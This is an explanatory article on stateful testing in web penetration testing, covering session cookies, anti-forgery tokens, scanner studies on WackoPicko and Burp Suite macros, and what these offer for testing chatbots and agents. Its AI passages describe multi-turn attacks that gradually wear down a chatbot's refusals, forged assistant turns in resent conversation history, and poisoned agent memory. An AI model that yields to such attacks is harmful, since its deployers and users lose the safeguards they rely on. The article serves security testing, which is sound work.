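# Stateful workflow testing in web penetration testing and what it offers for testing chatbots and AI agents

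## How web applications and chat systems remember earlier steps

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a computer system and then tell its owner what weaknesses they found. When they test a web application, such as a shop or a bank's site, much of the work concerns state, which is anything the system keeps from earlier interactions that changes how it handles the next one. A checkout page has state because what it shows depends on what the customer put in the basket earlier. Chatbots also have state, as do agents, which are language models that can use tools to act, for example by issuing refunds or editing files. Some of the software that now tests chatbots and agents borrows ideas from web testing. A common complaint about such software is that it sends one message, reads one reply, and so misses any attack that unfolds over a conversation. Judging this complaint requires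 knowing where web applications and chat systems keep their state.

### Cookies, sessions and hidden values

HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange messages, does not keep track of earlier requests. *HTTP/1.1*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, defines it as a "stateless application-level request/response protocol". A server can interpret each request without reference to any other, and nothing in the protocol itself marks two requests as coming from the same person. In its guidance for developers who build on HTTP, the IETF also warns that a server may process two requests in a different order from the one in which the client sent them. A client that needs strict order has to wait until the final response to the first request has begun before it sends the second.

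HTTP does not itself keep a memory of earlier requests, but most applications built on it do. The most common method starts with a cookie, a short string that the server asks the browser to store and send back. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) gives an example in which the server's response contains the header `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` and the browser returns `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` on later requests. The number is a session identifier, which ties each request to a session, a series of requests that the server treats as coming from one user. The number has no meaning in itself, but the server uses it as a key to look up its own record of who has logged in and what is in the basket.

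A cookie can also hold the information directly, as in Barth's example of one that stores the user's preferred language. For sensitive information, Barth prefers the identifier, partly because an attacker could otherwise combine cookie contents from two separate interactions and present the server with a history that never happened.

MDN's *Session management*, part of Mozilla's documentation for web developers, describes a middle way in which the client holds the state and the server signs it. The server checks the signature on each request and then trusts the contents without looking anything up. This suits applications that run on many servers, but it makes a session hard to end early because there is no central record to delete. The design's security also depends entirely on the signature check. Some software libraries used to accept unsigned tokens, which let attackers write their own.

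A server can also store state in a hidden form field, such as an order number, which the browser sends back along with whatever the user typed. The field isn't visible on the page, but the user can easily read and change it. Finally, the application's database stores orders, balances and refunds, which remain after the session ends.

### Anti-forgery tokens

Some hidden values guard against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), but they also make it harder for a tester to record a request and send it again. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a victim who has logged in to a bank and then visits an attacker's page. That page contains a form addressed to the bank, with the recipient and an amount of 1000 already filled in, and a script that submits the form as soon as the page loads. The browser may attach the bank's cookie, as it would to the victim's own requests.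 If it does, the bank's server finds a valid session and transfers the money.

The usual defence is an anti-forgery token (or CSRF token), an unpredictable value that the server puts in its own page and checks when the form is submitted. *Bypassing CSRF token validation*, by PortSwigger, the company behind the widely used Burp Suite web testing tools, shows a form for changing an email address. The form has a visible field for the address and a hidden field, `csrf`, containing a random 32-character string. The browser sends both, and a server that checks the string correctly rejects requests from an attacker's page because that page cannot guess it.

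How often the token changes determines how long a tester can reuse a recorded request. Montana State University's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* sets the minimum at one token per user session and allows for a new one with every request. A recorded request should keep working until the session ends if the token is per session, but it fails the second time if the token is per request. MDN considers this a benefit, because an attacker who discovers a used token can't reuse it. With per-request tokens, a testing tool has to load the page that holds the form, find the new token and copy it into the request under test before sending it.

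Burp's documentation, PortSwigger's *Sessions settings*, mentions this problem and two related ones. The application may end the testing session, and some functions accept a request only after a series of other requests, the setup steps, has put the application in the right state. Burp can replay the setup steps with a macro, a recorded sequence of requests that runs before or after the one under test.

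Some token flaws only show up across sessions. According to PortSwigger, some applications keep a single pool of issued tokens and accept any of them from any user. To find this flaw, a tester has to submit a token from one user's session in another's. A tool that examines each request by itself would miss it, because the token and the response would both look correct.

### Two designs for a conversation

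Language models handle each request separately, much like HTTP. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers who call the company's models from their own software, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". The client or the server therefore has to supply the earlier turns. A turn is one user message and the system's reply, including any tool calls in between. In one common design, the client resends the whole conversation with every new message. In the other, the server stores the conversation under an ID, and the client sends only the ID and the new message.

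Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant where order 1182 is, then whether it is too late to return it, and then asks for the money back. The second and third messages make no sense without the first. Using OpenAI's field names, the client sends the following:

| Turn | Resent history | Stored conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `input`: the question about the order | `conversation`: the ID; `input`: the question about the order |
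| 2 | `input`: the first question, the first reply, the question about returns | `conversation`: the same ID; `input`: the question about returns |
| 3 | `input`: both questions, both replies, the refund request | `conversation`: the same ID; `input`: the refund request |

Each message in `input` has a `role` (user or assistant) and a `content` field with the text. Every request also names the model. The stored design needs one extra call before the first turn to create the conversation and get its ID.

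The table leaves out tool calls. If the assistant looked up the order in the shop's database, the lookup and its result are also part of the history. A stored conversation keeps them automatically, but a client that resends the history has to include them itself. For models that reason before answering, OpenAI tells developers to preserve every item of the earlier output, including encrypted reasoning. Software that copies only the visible text therefore sends the model an incomplete history.

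In OpenAI's variant of the stored design, each request after the first includes a `previous_response_id`, the ID of the reply it continues from. Two different third turns can therefore branch from the same second turn. OpenAI saves these replies for 30 days by default, though a developer can switch saving off. Stored conversations have no such limit. According to OpenAI, a request that continues from an earlier reply still incurs charges for all the earlier input. The model must process the old turns whether the application or OpenAI supplies them, and they take up room in its context window, the maximum amount of text that one request can use.

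The same split appears in tools that attack chatbots, though the parameter names differ from OpenAI's. Palo Alto Networks' *Multi-Turn Conversations* documents AI Red Teaming, a commercial product that runs automated attacks on language models and applications built with them. If the target stores the conversation, the example code creates a session once and then sends a `session_id` and a `message` at each turn. Otherwise, it sends a `messages` list that grows with each turn.

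Both methods would be familiar to a web tester, since the conversation ID serves the same purpose as a session cookie and resent history looks like state held by the client. The second comparison is weaker because a web server is supposed to sign state that it gives to the client. In one example in the OpenAI guide, the developer writes a past conversation by hand, a knock-knock joke that includes an assistant message asking who is there, although no model produced that message. A plain assistant message in such a list has no proof of where it came from, which is close to the situation that Barth wanted to avoid with cookies.

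A customer can edit the earlier turns of a chatbot conversation only where the browser holds them, or where the shop's server accepts a history from the browser without checking it. The "client" in these guides is often the shop's own server. The customer's browser may send only a cookie and the new message to that server, which then fetches the history from its database and resends all of it to the model. An outside tester of that chatbot therefore sees a conversation stored on the server, even though the developer can see the server resending the history to the model.

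### Where state can live

Putting the web and chat designs together gives five places to look.

| Place | In a web application | In a chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Cookies, hidden form values, signed tokens | A conversation ID, or the whole history |
| The server session | Who has logged in, what is in the basket | The same, plus a link to the current conversation |
| The business database | Orders, balances, refunds | The same records, which an agent reads and changes through its tools |
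| The conversation text | No close equivalent | Messages, tool calls and tool results |
| Lasting memory or files | Saved preferences and uploaded files | Notes and files that an agent writes in one conversation and reads in another |

Web applications have everything in the first three rows. They also store plenty of text, such as reviews and support tickets, but the code normally decides what to do next from fixed fields such as an order's status. The wording of a ticket doesn't change the refund rules. In a conversation with a language model, the wording mostly determines the next reply, so the conversation text has its own row even though it is stored on a client or a server.

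An agent's lasting memory is only partly like a saved preference on a website. Both persist in much the same way, but the website's code reads the preference for one purpose, whereas the agent's note goes back into the model's input as more text. Palo Alto Networks' *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* mentions that multi-turn tests might reveal poisoned agent memory, though it doesn't describe how. Lasting memory also overlaps with the row above, because a developer can reuse one of OpenAI's stored conversations "across sessions, devices, or jobs", which then serves the same purpose.

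Some rows describe state that is easier for a tester to reset. A new login starts a fresh server session and a new conversation starts with an empty history, but neither removes a refund that the previous test left in the database or a note that the agent wrote to itself.

### Tests, tools and oracles

The complaint about single requests can refer to penetration tests, black-box scanners or test harnesses. A penetration test is a job that people do, often over days or weeks, with whatever tools they find useful. One such tool is a black-box scanner, which explores a running application from outside and tests it automatically, without its source code. A test harness is the software that sends test inputs to a system, keeps track of the session and records the results. A scanner contains a harness of some kind, and a tester may write a small one as a script for a particular problem.

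Burp Suite includes both a scanner and tools with which a tester sends and alters requests. According to PortSwigger, the scanner manages its own sessions while it explores an application, and most of the session rules that a tester sets up don't apply then. A claim about how Burp handles state could therefore be true of only one of these parts, so it helps to distinguish them. Testers also have guidance that doesn't depend on any tool's abilities. *Testing for Session Management*, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guides, treats the way an application keeps state for a user as a separate test area.

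The Palo Alto Networks product can hold a conversation with its target in either design, but the setting that enables attacks over several turns is off by default, so users who don't turn it on get only single-turn attacks.

Any test also needs an oracle, the rule or judge that decides from the evidence whether the test exposed a flaw. For example, to test a form for changing an email address, a tester sends the request without its anti-forgery token and then loads the account page. If the page shows the new address, the server accepted a request it should have refused. A few lines of code can check this.

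Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to promise a refund before checking the order. After three turns, the assistant replies that it will make sure the customer isn't out of pocket. A person or a second language model has to read the exchange and decide whether that counts as a promise, and two judges may well disagree. If the assistant is an agent and has issued the refund, that is easier to establish because the shop's database contains a record of it.

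Were the harnesses that grew out of web testing limited to single requests? Which of the techniques that web testers developed for testing state still work on chatbots and agents? One of these techniques is the search for workflow bypass, which means reaching the end of a required sequence while skipping, repeating or reordering its steps.

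## The case that web-derived tools test one request at a time

In *Why AI Red Teaming is different from traditional security*, Mend.io, a company that sells security testing software, writes that scanners are "designed to test single requests or fixed inputs" and don't simulate an attacker who works on a chatbot over several turns. Its example is a user who starts with harmless questions, moves on to hypothetical ones and gradually wears down the model's refusals until it produces content that the system should block. Mend.io recommends red teaming instead, which means attacking a system as an adversary would, and offers its own guide to the subject. The company therefore has a commercial reason to draw the contrast sharply, although it also calls the older scanning techniques essential.

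Researchers who build web scanners have made a similar complaint about testing ordinary websites. In *ReScan* (2023), Drakonakis, Ioannidis and Polakis write that existing tools "typically simply replay requests" and don't follow the steps that properly move an application from one state to another. *EvoCrawl* (2023), a master's thesis by Guo, is harsher, saying that earlier tools have only simplistic methods, if any, for exploring an application's states. These researchers were presenting new tools, so they too had a reason to emphasize the faults of older ones. But they built their tools to handle state, so they clearly think software can do it.

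The claim could mean three things. The first is that HTTP carries one request at a time, which is true but matters little for testing because session identifiers link the requests. The second is that automated scanners, by default, judge each request by its own response. The third is that web testing has no way to test a sequence at all. The second reading seems fairest, because Mend.io's sentence is about scanners. However, the company also says that scanning tools "can't reproduce" the way a model's safeguards weaken over a conversation, which is closer to saying that scanners have no way to test a sequence.

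Another of Mend.io's examples ignores state. The company contrasts AI systems with traditional applications, in which it says a request for a particular customer's invoice will always return the same record. But the record will change if the customer pays between requests, and the server may return a login page if the tester's session has expired.

### Eleven scanners and sixteen planted flaws

The best evidence on how scanners behave comes from *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* by Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010). They built WackoPicko, a working website where people share photos, comment on them and buy high-quality copies, and planted sixteen flaws in it. They ran eleven scanners on it, eight commercial and three open-source, and restored it to the same starting point before each run.

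A typical scanner has three parts. A crawler follows links to find pages and input fields, an attack module sends values that might trigger a flaw, and an analysis module looks for signs of the flaw in the responses. When a page had several fields, the scanners generally attacked one field per request. This design suits flaws that show up in the response to the request that triggered them, though it doesn't rule out testing sequences of requests.

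Doupé and colleagues tried each scanner in three configurations. In the simplest, they gave it only the address of the home page. In the next, they added a username and password or a recorded login. In the last, a person browsed the vulnerable pages while the scanner recorded the traffic. This person also uploaded a picture, bought another and applied a coupon to the order before the scan began. No scanner found any of the following eight flaws in any configuration.

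| Flaw | How an attacker exploits it | What stopped the scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable administrator session | Guess the session identifier, which goes up with each new session | They had no administrator login, and the site issues the identifier only after one |
| Weak administrator password | Log in as "admin" with the password "admin" | One scanner got in but didn't report it |
| Open user profiles | Change the user number in a link to a sample profile | Only three tried another number, and none worked out which pages should need a login |
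| Stored database injection | Register with a first name that contains database commands, then open a page listing users with similar names | Five created accounts, but none found the flaw |
| Directory traversal | Upload a picture with a tag that points outside the upload folder | Only two managed to upload a picture, and only after a demonstration |
| Script in a picture comment | Post a comment that contains a script and confirm it on a preview page | Probably the preview page, which displayed the script harmlessly |
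| Unprotected photo links | Open the address of a paid photo without an account | They had no information about who was entitled to the photo |
| Reusable coupon | Apply one coupon repeatedly until the order costs nothing | They had no information about how often a coupon should work |

Some of these failures don't involve sequences of requests. Opening someone else's profile takes a single request, and the hard part is recognising that the page should have been private. Several tools failed on the picture upload because they had faulty software for passing on a browser's traffic. The database injection, the picture comment and the coupon are better evidence, because each needs at least two steps in the right order.

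The picture comment flaw is stored cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker saves JavaScript on a site so that it runs in later visitors' browsers. WackoPicko also has a simpler version of this flaw in its guestbook, where a visitor can submit a comment without logging in or confirming anything. Ten of the eleven scanners found the guestbook flaw in at least one configuration, and five found it in the simplest configuration. None of the eleven found the picture comment flaw, which requires the attacker to log in, write a comment and confirm it on a preview page.

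In the simplest configuration, Hailstorm posted 25 comments and NTOSpider posted one, so both had created an account and logged in. All of Hailstorm's comments read "Default text". After a person had demonstrated the steps, every scanner could post a comment, but only four posted anything other than the demonstrator's text. One of these four, Webinspect, posted a comment containing a working attack but did not report the flaw.

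Doupé and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. The preview page converted special characters so that a browser would display the script as text instead of running it. Most scanners detected this and stopped trying to inject scripts, although the picture page lacked this protection. If this explanation is right, Webinspect completed the whole sequence, but its oracle failed because it relied on the preview instead of the page where the attack took effect.

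The reusable coupon is a business logic flaw, a weakness in the rules of an application's process that an attacker can exploit with individually valid inputs. Only Hailstorm reached the vulnerable address in the simplest configuration, but all eleven scanners reached it after the demonstration. AppScan sent it 329 requests and Burp sent 314, but neither reported the flaw. It isn't clear from these counts whether any of the requests reused a valid coupon. Even if some did, the second discount would probably have looked like the first, and a scanner can't identify it as an error without the shop's rules.

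A group of students with average security skills also examined WackoPicko. They missed only the unprotected photo links and found both the picture comment flaw and the coupon flaw. This counts against the claim that web testing cannot handle sequences, since people without unusual expertise did so on a site where every scanner had failed.

Eight years later, Khalil (2018), in *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest*, ran five open-source scanners and the professional version of Burp Suite on the same site. All six missed the same eight flaws. By default, none of them tried to comment on a picture, and Khalil thinks they couldn't handle the comment form's type of text box. That is a more basic problem than being unable to follow a sequence. Khalil then demonstrated how to post and confirm a comment while Burp and ZAP, one of the open-source scanners, recorded the steps. Both tools could then post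 comments, but they still missed the flaw.

Khalil also found that five of the six scanners had created accounts on the site, between 111 and 364 each, without using any of them to log in. They probably registered by accident while putting data into every form they found. To keep the scanners logged in, Khalil had to supply a username and password and exclude the logout link from the scan. With this help and the demonstrations, Burp found all eight of the other flaws.

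Khalil used the same site and the same planted flaws, so the two studies don't cover a broad sample of web applications. One of the scanners, Skipfish, also hadn't been updated in eight years. Still, the repeated result makes it harder to dismiss the 2010 findings as problems that only early products had.

### Working out an application's state from outside

In the 2010 study, Doupé and colleagues called for scanners that track the state of the application under test. In *Enemy of the State* (2012), Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues built one that infers an application's states using only its own requests and the application's responses.

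They illustrate the idea with a site that has a home page, a login page and a page that users can open only after logging in. The scanner requests the home page, then the login page, then the home page again. The second copy contains a link that the first one lacked. The two requests for the home page were identical, so something on the server must have changed between them. The scanner treats any such difference as evidence of a new state, and otherwise assumes that the state has stayed the same.

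The reasoning relies on a model called a Mealy machine, in which the current state and the input together determine the output and the next state. If the same input produces a different output, the machine can't have been in the same state both times. The same output doesn't prove that the state was the same, because two states may respond identically to one request and differently to another. The 2012 scanner depends on finding cases where the same request gets different answers, but Mend.io's invoice example assumes that this never happens in a traditional application.

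To apply the rule, the scanner needs to decide when two responses count as different. It compares the links and forms on each page, since these determine what a user can do next. Comparing the full text would be too sensitive, because a new comment would make a page look different even if a user could still do the same things on it. The scanner also groups pages with a similar structure, so two shopping carts with different numbers of items can count as the same kind of page. This grouping stops it from following the links in an online calendar forever.

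Once the scanner has detected a change, it has to find the request responsible. Any request between the two identical ones could have caused it. The scanner gives each of them a score and selects the highest:

`score = 1 − (1 − (t + 1)/(n + 1))² + b/(d + 1)`

Here *n* is the number of times the scanner has made the request, *t* is the number of times it has identified that request as the cause of a change, and *d* is the number of requests made between this request and the one that revealed the change. *b* is 0.2 for a POST request, which normally submits data, and 0.1 for a GET request, which normally just fetches a page.

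Suppose the scanner loads a shop's home page, submits the login form for the first time, opens a help page for the fourth time and loads the home page again, which now looks different. It hasn't yet linked the login or the help page to a change, so *t* is 0 for both. The login is a POST request with one request after it, and scores 1 − (1/2)² + 0.2/2 = 0.85. The help page scores 1 − (4/5)² + 0.1/1 = 0.46, so the scanner selects the login. It may sometimes choose wrongly, but if it later repeats the chosen request many times without a change, *n* rises, the score falls and the mistake becomes less likely to recur.

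The scanner must then merge duplicate states. At first it records every change as a new state, so a series of logins and logouts would produce a long list of states for a site that was only switching between two. The scanner finds the duplicates by graph colouring. It represents each recorded state as a point and draws a line between two points if their states can't be the same, either because an identical request produced different kinds of page in each or because they have no pages in common. It then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, and merges the states that share a colour.

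The scanner also checks whether the same request leads to different states from two states it has treated as identical. If it does, the two starting states must be different, so the scanner adds a line between them and colours the graph again. It repeats this until it has no more lines to add.

The scanner explores by making one request at a time, normally following a link or form on the last page it received, much as a person would. This lets it preview a comment and then confirm it. When it has a choice, it prioritises requests that are unlikely to change the state, so that it can explore as much as possible before doing something irreversible, such as making a purchase.

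The scanner begins fuzzing only after this exploration, sending many unusual or malicious inputs to see whether any cause a fault. It can attack a request repeatedly as long as the request doesn't change the application's state. When the state does change, the scanner looks for a series of requests that leads back to the earlier state. If there isn't one, or it doesn't work, the scanner resets the whole application and repeats the earlier requests. These repeated requests are setup steps that the scanner has found itself and that a tester might otherwise record by hand in a Burp macro.

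The method requires the tester to be able to reset the application, for instance by running it in a virtual machine. Nobody else can use the application during the scan, because their actions would change its responses in ways that look like effects of the scanner's own requests. The researchers even removed a list of recently active users from one of the forums they tested, because it changed with time. These requirements are reasonable for a private test copy, but they make the scanner unsuitable for a live public site.

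### How much the state-aware scanner gained

Doupé and colleagues tested the scanner on eight applications, from a conference site with about 800 lines of code to a discussion forum with about 110,000. They compared it with two open-source scanners, w3af and skipfish, and with wget, a simple program that follows links and downloads pages. The state-aware scanner used w3af's own fuzzing component, so any extra code it reached should come from how it explored the application.

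The table gives the amount of application code that each scanner ran, as a percentage above or below what wget ran.

| Application | State-aware scanner | w3af | skipfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery | +16.2% | +15.8% | +11.0% |
| phpBB v2 | +38.3% | +1.0% | +5.1% |
| phpBB v3 | +115.5% | +16.2% | +60.2% |
| SCARF | +67.0% | +21.6% | +55.7% |
| Vanilla Forums | +30.9% | +1.1% | −2.3% |
| WackoPicko v2 | +241.9% | +101.2% | +194.8% |
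| WordPress v2 | +14.5% | +12.5% | −18.3% |
| WordPress v3 | +9.8% | +9.2% | +3.9% |

The state-aware scanner came first on every application, but its lead over w3af ranged from less than half a percentage point on Gallery to about 141 points on WackoPicko. The lead was small on Gallery and both versions of WordPress, which the researchers tested without logging in. On the other five, they gave their own scanner a username and password, and gave the other scanners a cookie from an already-open session. If w3af or skipfish followed the logout link, it could not log back in, while the state-aware scanner could detect the change and log in again. Much of its lead may therefore come from staying logged in rather than from finding long or unusual sequences.

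The gain in flaws found was smaller than the gain in code run. The state-aware scanner found three flaws that both w3af and skipfish missed, one each in phpBB v2, SCARF and WackoPicko. It found none in five of the eight applications, and w3af and skipfish each found some that it missed. Running more code gives a scanner more chances to find a flaw, but its attacks still have to work and its oracle has to detect the result.

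The flaw in SCARF, the conference site, was an ordinary script injection in a comment form. w3af missed it because it logged itself out before reaching the comment page. skipfish reached the page but labelled it "Response varies randomly, skipping checks", when its own requests were causing the changes. skipfish also missed the simple script injection in WackoPicko's guestbook because it gave that page the same label. A scanner that relies on pages staying the same treats a change of state as random variation, whereas the 2012 scanner uses the change to find out what its requests have done.

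### Tracing an input to another page

Even the 2012 scanner couldn't find the flaw in WackoPicko's picture comments. *Black Widow* (Eriksson, Pellegrino and Sabelfeld, 2021) reports that the 2012 scanner posted an empty comment because it attacked each form separately. Another scanner, Arachni, posted a comment containing a script but didn't detect the script when it appeared on the picture page. The paper's own scanner, also called Black Widow, was the first to find the flaw.

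Black Widow records the steps that led to each page or form. To return to a form, it finds the last GET request in that record and repeats the steps from there in a real browser. Loading each page afresh also gives it a current anti-forgery token. Following the recorded steps matters on WackoPicko, which discards a comment if the user leaves the preview page without confirming it.

The other important technique is tracing inputs. Black Widow puts a different random string of eight letters, such as "frcvwwzm", into each input field and looks for it on every page it visits afterwards. If a string typed into a comment form turns up on a picture page, the scanner records the connection and checks the picture page for results whenever it attacks the comment form. Its oracle is also stricter than a search for suspicious text. Each injected script calls a special function with its own number, and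 Black Widow reports a flaw only when the browser has run that function.

Eriksson and colleagues compared the Black Widow scanner with seven other tools on ten applications. Black Widow found 25 distinct script injection flaws, more than three times as many as the next best tool. Six of them were previously unknown and affected HotCRP, osCommerce, PrestaShop and WordPress. Getting through a series of steps contributed to nine of the findings, and connecting an input on one page with its appearance on another contributed to thirteen. The scanner reported no false alarms.

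Black Widow also reached far more code. Across all the applications, the lines it ran that the 2012 scanner missed were equal to 179% of all the lines the older scanner ran. The older scanner did better only on Drupal, where Black Widow logged out early and couldn't log back in because Drupal doesn't show a login form when it refuses a request. When the researchers blocked the logout link, the two tools achieved similar coverage. So nine years after *Enemy of the State*, a sophisticated scanner could still miss a large part of an application by following a logout link.

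ReScan, by Drakonakis and colleagues, gives some insight into how ordinary scanners work. It is a program that sits between an existing scanner and the application. When the scanner sends a request, ReScan uses a real browser to carry out the steps needed to reach that point. It also checks whether the session is still logged in and logs in again if necessary. If ReScan finds that a submitted value appears on another page, it fetches that page and adds its content to the response it returns to the scanner.

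ReScan uses this last step because it can't change how the scanner detects flaws. It can only put the evidence where the scanner checks, in the response to the request that carried the attack. With ReScan, the scanners found 66% more reflected script injections, which appear in the immediate response, and 161% more stored ones, which may appear elsewhere. Some of the improvement must come from using a full browser, but the larger gain for stored injections is what one would expect if the scanners had been checking for each attack only in the response to the request that carried it.

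Guo focuses on finding the right order of actions. On the WordPress page for writing a post, for example, a user has to click a "+" button before certain other buttons appear. EvoCrawl tries sequences of clicks and form entries, keeps those that reveal new parts of the page or change the application's data, and alters them slightly to produce the next set. When a click reveals a new button, later sequences can include that button after the click. According to Guo, Black Widow wastes time on combinations of unrelated events.

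In tests on ten applications, EvoCrawl increased code coverage by 48% on average and submitted forms 14 times as often as the next best of the four scanners Guo compared it with. It also looks for pages and records that one user can open even though they belong to another. These resemble two of the flaws that every scanner missed on WackoPicko, the open user profiles and the unprotected photo links.

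Researchers have also worked on testing sequences of requests in web APIs, the interfaces through which programs use an online service. Valid sequences are somewhat easier to find there because developers often publish a specification that lists the available requests and the values each one takes and returns. *RESTler: Stateful REST API Fuzzing* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2019) describes a tool that uses this specification to order requests. If one request creates a project and returns its ID, and another needs a project ID, RESTler sends the first before the second. It also avoids combinations that the service has already refused. RESTler's main purpose is to build valid sequences, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that web testing handles only single requests.

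### Which readings the evidence supports

The claim that web-derived tools test one request at a time by default holds up fairly well. Most of the scanners in the 2010 and 2018 studies could get through a simple form, but they lost their sessions, struggled with confirmation steps and missed effects that appeared on a later page. ReScan's workaround suggests that some widely used scanners still missed these later effects in 2023. The claim does not hold for every automated scanner, since Black Widow and EvoCrawl are exceptions.

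Web testing does have methods for testing sequences. The students found the picture comment flaw by hand in 2010, and Black Widow later found it automatically. Testers also have established manual methods for finding steps that a user can skip or repeat.

The reusable coupon is harder for the scanners to detect. None of the tools described here found it, and Black Widow wasn't designed to, because it tests only for script injection. A script that runs when it shouldn't is a fault on almost any website, so scanners can use the same oracle across sites. But whether a second discount is a fault depends on the shop, so a scanner could apply the coupon twice and still need a person to specify that the shop allows only one discount per order.

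Mend.io's example of a user who gradually wears down a chatbot is more like the coupon example than the script example. The test harness has to send the messages in order and keep the conversation going, a problem web tools have largely solved. It also has to detect that the last reply goes too far, which depends on what the chatbot is supposed to refuse.

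## How web testing tools keep and rebuild a session

In 2011, a year after Doupé and colleagues published their first scanner study, PortSwigger added features to Burp Suite that keep a session alive and bring an application to the right step before each test. A tester who already understands a process sets them up once, and Burp then repeats the tedious parts. Unlike the 2012 research scanner, these features don't explore an application's states by themselves.

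### What Burp does before it sends a request

Several of Burp's tools send requests, and they share the same session features. The Proxy sits between the tester's browser and the application and records the traffic. Repeater resends a single request that the tester edits by hand, while Intruder sends one request many times with different values in chosen fields. The Scanner looks for flaws automatically.

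A session handling rule consists of a scope and a list of actions. The scope limits the rule to certain Burp tools, certain addresses, or requests that contain a particular parameter (a named value, such as a form field). Before Burp sends a request, it works out which rules apply and performs their actions in order. In an example from PortSwigger, one rule adds cookies to every request, a second checks the login on every request to one domain, and a third fetches a new token for requests to a certain address that contain a `__csrftoken` parameter.

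The cookies come from the cookie jar, a store that all of Burp's tools share. By default, the jar collects cookies from traffic that passes through the Proxy, so a tester can log in with a browser and then send requests in the same session from Intruder or Repeater.

PortSwigger's *Session handling rule editor* describes how Burp checks whether a session is still logged in. Burp sends a request or runs a macro, then searches the response for text or a pattern that the tester has chosen, such as a greeting with the user's name. If the session has ended, Burp can run another macro to log in again and then put the new cookies into the waiting request. It can also open a browser for the tester to log in, which helps when the site requires a number from a physical device or the answer to a puzzle. Checking before every request wastes time on a site that rarely ends sessions, so the tester can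 configure Burp to check only after a set number of requests.

To get a fresh anti-forgery token, Burp runs a macro that loads the page with the form. The tester builds this macro by picking requests from the Proxy's history. According to PortSwigger's *Macro editor*, each parameter in a macro either has a preset value or takes its value from an earlier response. In the second case, Burp looks in that response for a field with the same name that the page would submit to the same address. Burp tries to match parameters to earlier responses automatically when the tester records the macro, but it may miss a token inside JavaScript, and the tester then has to mark where the token is.

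Burp doesn't apply a rule to a request if the rule would update the parameter under test. If Intruder is trying altered session cookies, for instance, a rule that put the valid cookie back would ruin the test.

The last important action is the post-request macro, which runs after Burp sends the request under test and continues the process from there. This action has to come last in the list because Burp applies no further rules or actions to that request afterwards.

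### Testing a field at step 3 of five

Suppose an insurer's website takes customers through five forms to make a claim. On the first four they enter a policy number, the date and place of the accident, a description of the damage and their bank details, and on the fifth they confirm a summary. After the first form, the server issues a claim number, which each later page includes in a hidden field along with a single-use anti-forgery token. A tester wants to know whether the description field on the third form accepts malicious input.

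Sending the step 3 request again with a new description won't work. The token in it is stale, and the server may already have moved that claim on to step 4. The tester therefore records one macro that leads up to step 3 and another that finishes the form. For each test value, Burp sends six requests:

| Request | Part of | Copied from the previous response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the first form | Macro before the test | Nothing |
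| 2. Submit step 1, the policy number | Macro before the test | Token |
| 3. Submit step 2, the date and place | Macro before the test | New token, claim number |
| 4. Submit step 3, with the test value as the description | The test itself | New token, claim number |
| 5. Submit step 4, the bank details | Macro after the test | New token, claim number |
| 6. Submit step 5, the confirmation | Macro after the test | New token, claim number |

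The session cookie comes from the cookie jar. The policy number, date, place and bank details are preset values from the tester's original recording, so the tester deliberately varies only the description.

Within a macro, Burp copies values from one response into the next request. The rule also needs settings that update request 4 from the last response of the first macro, and request 5 from the response to request 4. If either setting is missing, the process breaks at that point, even though both macros work separately.

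The second macro also can't use every value from earlier responses. In *Post-Macro extracting parameter from last response* (Gabriel, 2017), a thread on Burp's user forum, PortSwigger's support staff confirmed that a post-request macro couldn't take values from responses to earlier session handling actions. This causes no trouble in the insurance example because every page repeats the claim number. If the number appeared only in the response to step 1, request 5 couldn't take it from that response.

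After request 4, the server may return the bank details form whatever the description contained. The description might not appear again until the confirmation page, and a script hidden in it would run only there. Or the server might put the description into a database command, and show an error, only after the customer confirms the claim. Burp can therefore give Intruder or the Scanner the second macro's final response instead of the response to request 4. The tool then checks the page from step 5 for signs of a flaw that the tester triggered at step 3. In the previous studies, ReScan had to do something similar from outside for scanners that checked only the immediate response.

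But the tester has to choose between the two responses, and either choice can hide something. If the server rejects a description at step 3 with a revealing error message, Burp still sends the recorded requests for steps 4 and 5, and the tool may receive only a later error about a skipped step. A careful tester would run the test both ways. To examine the page that follows step 4, the tester could record a second, shorter macro that stops there.

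Skiba (2018), in *Testing Multi-Step Forms (Part 2)*, works through a smaller case with two pages of input and a summary. The summary may display the customer's entries safely, but when Skiba went back from it to the second page, the server had filled in the form with the earlier input, which gave an injected script another place to run. A macro that only goes forward would miss this, so the tester has to record the route back as well.

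If the insurer accepts every value in a run of 200 test values, the run takes 1,200 requests and leaves 200 claims in the database. The session features don't reduce the number of requests, and Burp can't withdraw the claims.

### How the feature grew

Before version 1.4, Burp had only limited session handling. Intruder could send one chosen request before each test request to obtain a new cookie, and the Scanner reused the cookies in the request the tester gave it. Stuttard (2011) announced the replacement in *Burp v1.4 preview* on 23 March, and Professional users could try the first version two days later. It had five kinds of action, including macros and the login check.

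Stuttard's posts include a complete example, a form for creating users that requires both a login and a one-time token. The example uses three rules and three macros. The macros load the user's landing page to check the session, log in if necessary, and fetch the form with its token. When Stuttard sends a single request from Repeater, the response takes a little longer than usual because Burp is sending several other requests in the background.

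That version could run the steps before a test but not the later steps needed to finish the process. In May, PortSwigger's *Professional 1.4beta3* (2011) added the post-request macro. According to its release notes, an application may take input at one stage and process it unsafely at a later one. In October, PortSwigger's *Professional 1.4.02* (2011) let testers mark tokens inside JavaScript, but Burp still couldn't automatically handle applications that changed both the token's name and its value with every request.

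Some later complaints are also out of date. Synopsys' *Authentication Token Obtain and Replace (ATOR) Burp plugin* says that Burp's macros can't replace values in the JSON or XML that many newer applications send instead of ordinary form fields. Burp's rule editor now has nine kinds of action. One replaces any matching part of a request, and PortSwigger recommends it for JSON.

### Two small applications that defeat a scanner

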